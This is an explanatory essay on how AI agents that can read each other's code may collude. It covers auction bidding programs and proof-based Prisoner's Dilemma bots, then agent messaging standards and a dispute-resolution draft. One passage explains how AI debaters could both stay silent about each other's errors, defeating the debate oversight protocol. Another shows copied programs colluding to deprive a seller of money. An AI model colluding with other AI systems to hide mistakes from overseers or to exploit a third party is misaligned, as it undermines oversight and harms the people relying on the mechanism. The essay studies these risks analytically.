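Agents can also find it easier to collude when they are copies of one program. Suppose a charity is selling a piano in a second-price auction. Alice values it at £600 and Bob at £500, and they bid through programs that can read each other's code. Both submit the same program, which privately receives its owner's value and follows this rule: "If the other program is identical to this one, bid zero. Otherwise, bid your owner's value."

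Both programs bid zero, so a coin toss decides who gets the piano and the charity receives no money. Alice gains £300 on average and Bob gains £250. If Alice switched to a program that always bid honestly, Bob's program would bid £500 and her gain would drop to £100. Bob would gain nothing by switching, so neither has a reason to change programs.

This is consistent with the proof that the auction is strategyproof, because that proof holds the other agents' reports fixed. When programs can read each other, Alice's choice of program changes Bob's bid. The colluders also don't need trust or side payments, because each program punishes any departure from the scheme.

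*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If both players submit it, neither can gain by changing programs. The scheme is fragile because CliqueBot defects even when the other program differs only in a code comment.

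DupocBot avoids this weakness. It cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though this looks circular because each must first prove that the other will cooperate.

The reason is related to Löb's theorem. Let X be the claim that two copies of DupocBot cooperate. If X had a short enough proof, both copies would find it and cooperate, so X would be true. According to Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length completes the argument.

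In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues formalized this theory in Lean. They specified the system in which the programs search for proofs and settled an open question about how DupocBot plays against a related program. Some of their theorems depend on an unsolved question about proof length, and the Lean statements make that dependence explicit.

Real AI agents rarely have complete access to each other. One may be able to question another without seeing its internal workings, or may know only that both come from the same company. Duclaux and colleagues therefore extended the model to programs that receive only partial information about their opponent. In their experiments, more information increased both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged when successful programs spread through a population.

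Some protocols, such as debate, rely on AI systems to expose each other's errors. The debate theorems assume that the two sides have opposed payoffs, so neither can gain by helping the other. If the systems also care about something else, they may both do better by staying silent about each other's mistakes. Limiting what they know about each other could make this silence harder to sustain.

### Standards for messages and disputes

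Companies are already connecting agents that represent different parties. Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), now under the Linux Foundation, in April 2025. By October 2026, according to Yao and colleagues, more than 150 organizations supported it. A2A specifies how agents publish descriptions of their abilities and exchange messages, and which stages a task goes through. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that it does not ensure that a negotiation is efficient, fair or resistant to manipulation. Those properties depend on the rules users build on top of A2A and on the models behind the agents.

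A2A also doesn't specify what happens when a customer is unhappy with an agent's work. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes an Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol for such disputes. An earlier proposal, Kotecha's *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (2025), was set to expire on 17 April 2026.

Stone published the first version in April 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Such drafts expire after six months unless updated. Stone intended the April version to become an internet standard, but is seeking only informational status for the current version, which is dated 4 September and expires on 8 March 2027. The task force's website lists it as an individual draft with no publication stream, so it is one author's proposal and not an agreed standard.

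The draft separates disputes that a program can settle from those that require an arbitrator. A program can check whether a signature is valid or a permission had expired. An arbitrator must decide whether the work was good enough, unless the parties agreed on tests that a program can run. A signed log can prove which actions an agent took, but not that they met the customer's needs. According to the draft, about 40% of decentralized arbitration cases depend on unclear specifications.

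The April version defines these properties:

- The payment stays in escrow until the dispute is settled, withdrawn or expired.
- No step alters an earlier record, and every change is a new signed event.
- Each event contains a hash of the one before it, starting from the log of the work.
- Only an arbitrator from a pool named in advance can issue a ruling.
- A program can derive the final payment from the record and the ruling.

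All of these are safety properties. They protect the record and the money during a dispute, but they do not ensure that the ruling is right or that parties benefit from behaving honestly. The draft also sets deadlines and allows only one appeal, which should help disputes end. If the arbitrators miss their deadline, the buyer gets a refund.

Suppose a buyer has received satisfactory work for $1,000 and disputes it anyway. The filing fee is $100, and the losing side also pays the arbitrators $20. If the buyer loses, the false claim costs at most $120 unless there is an appeal. If the buyer wins, it recovers the $1,000 and the filing fee. A false claim is therefore profitable on average if it succeeds more than about 11% of the time. A panel of AI arbitrators has four hours to decide at this price, so the success rate depends on both how often the panel is wrong and how often it is late.
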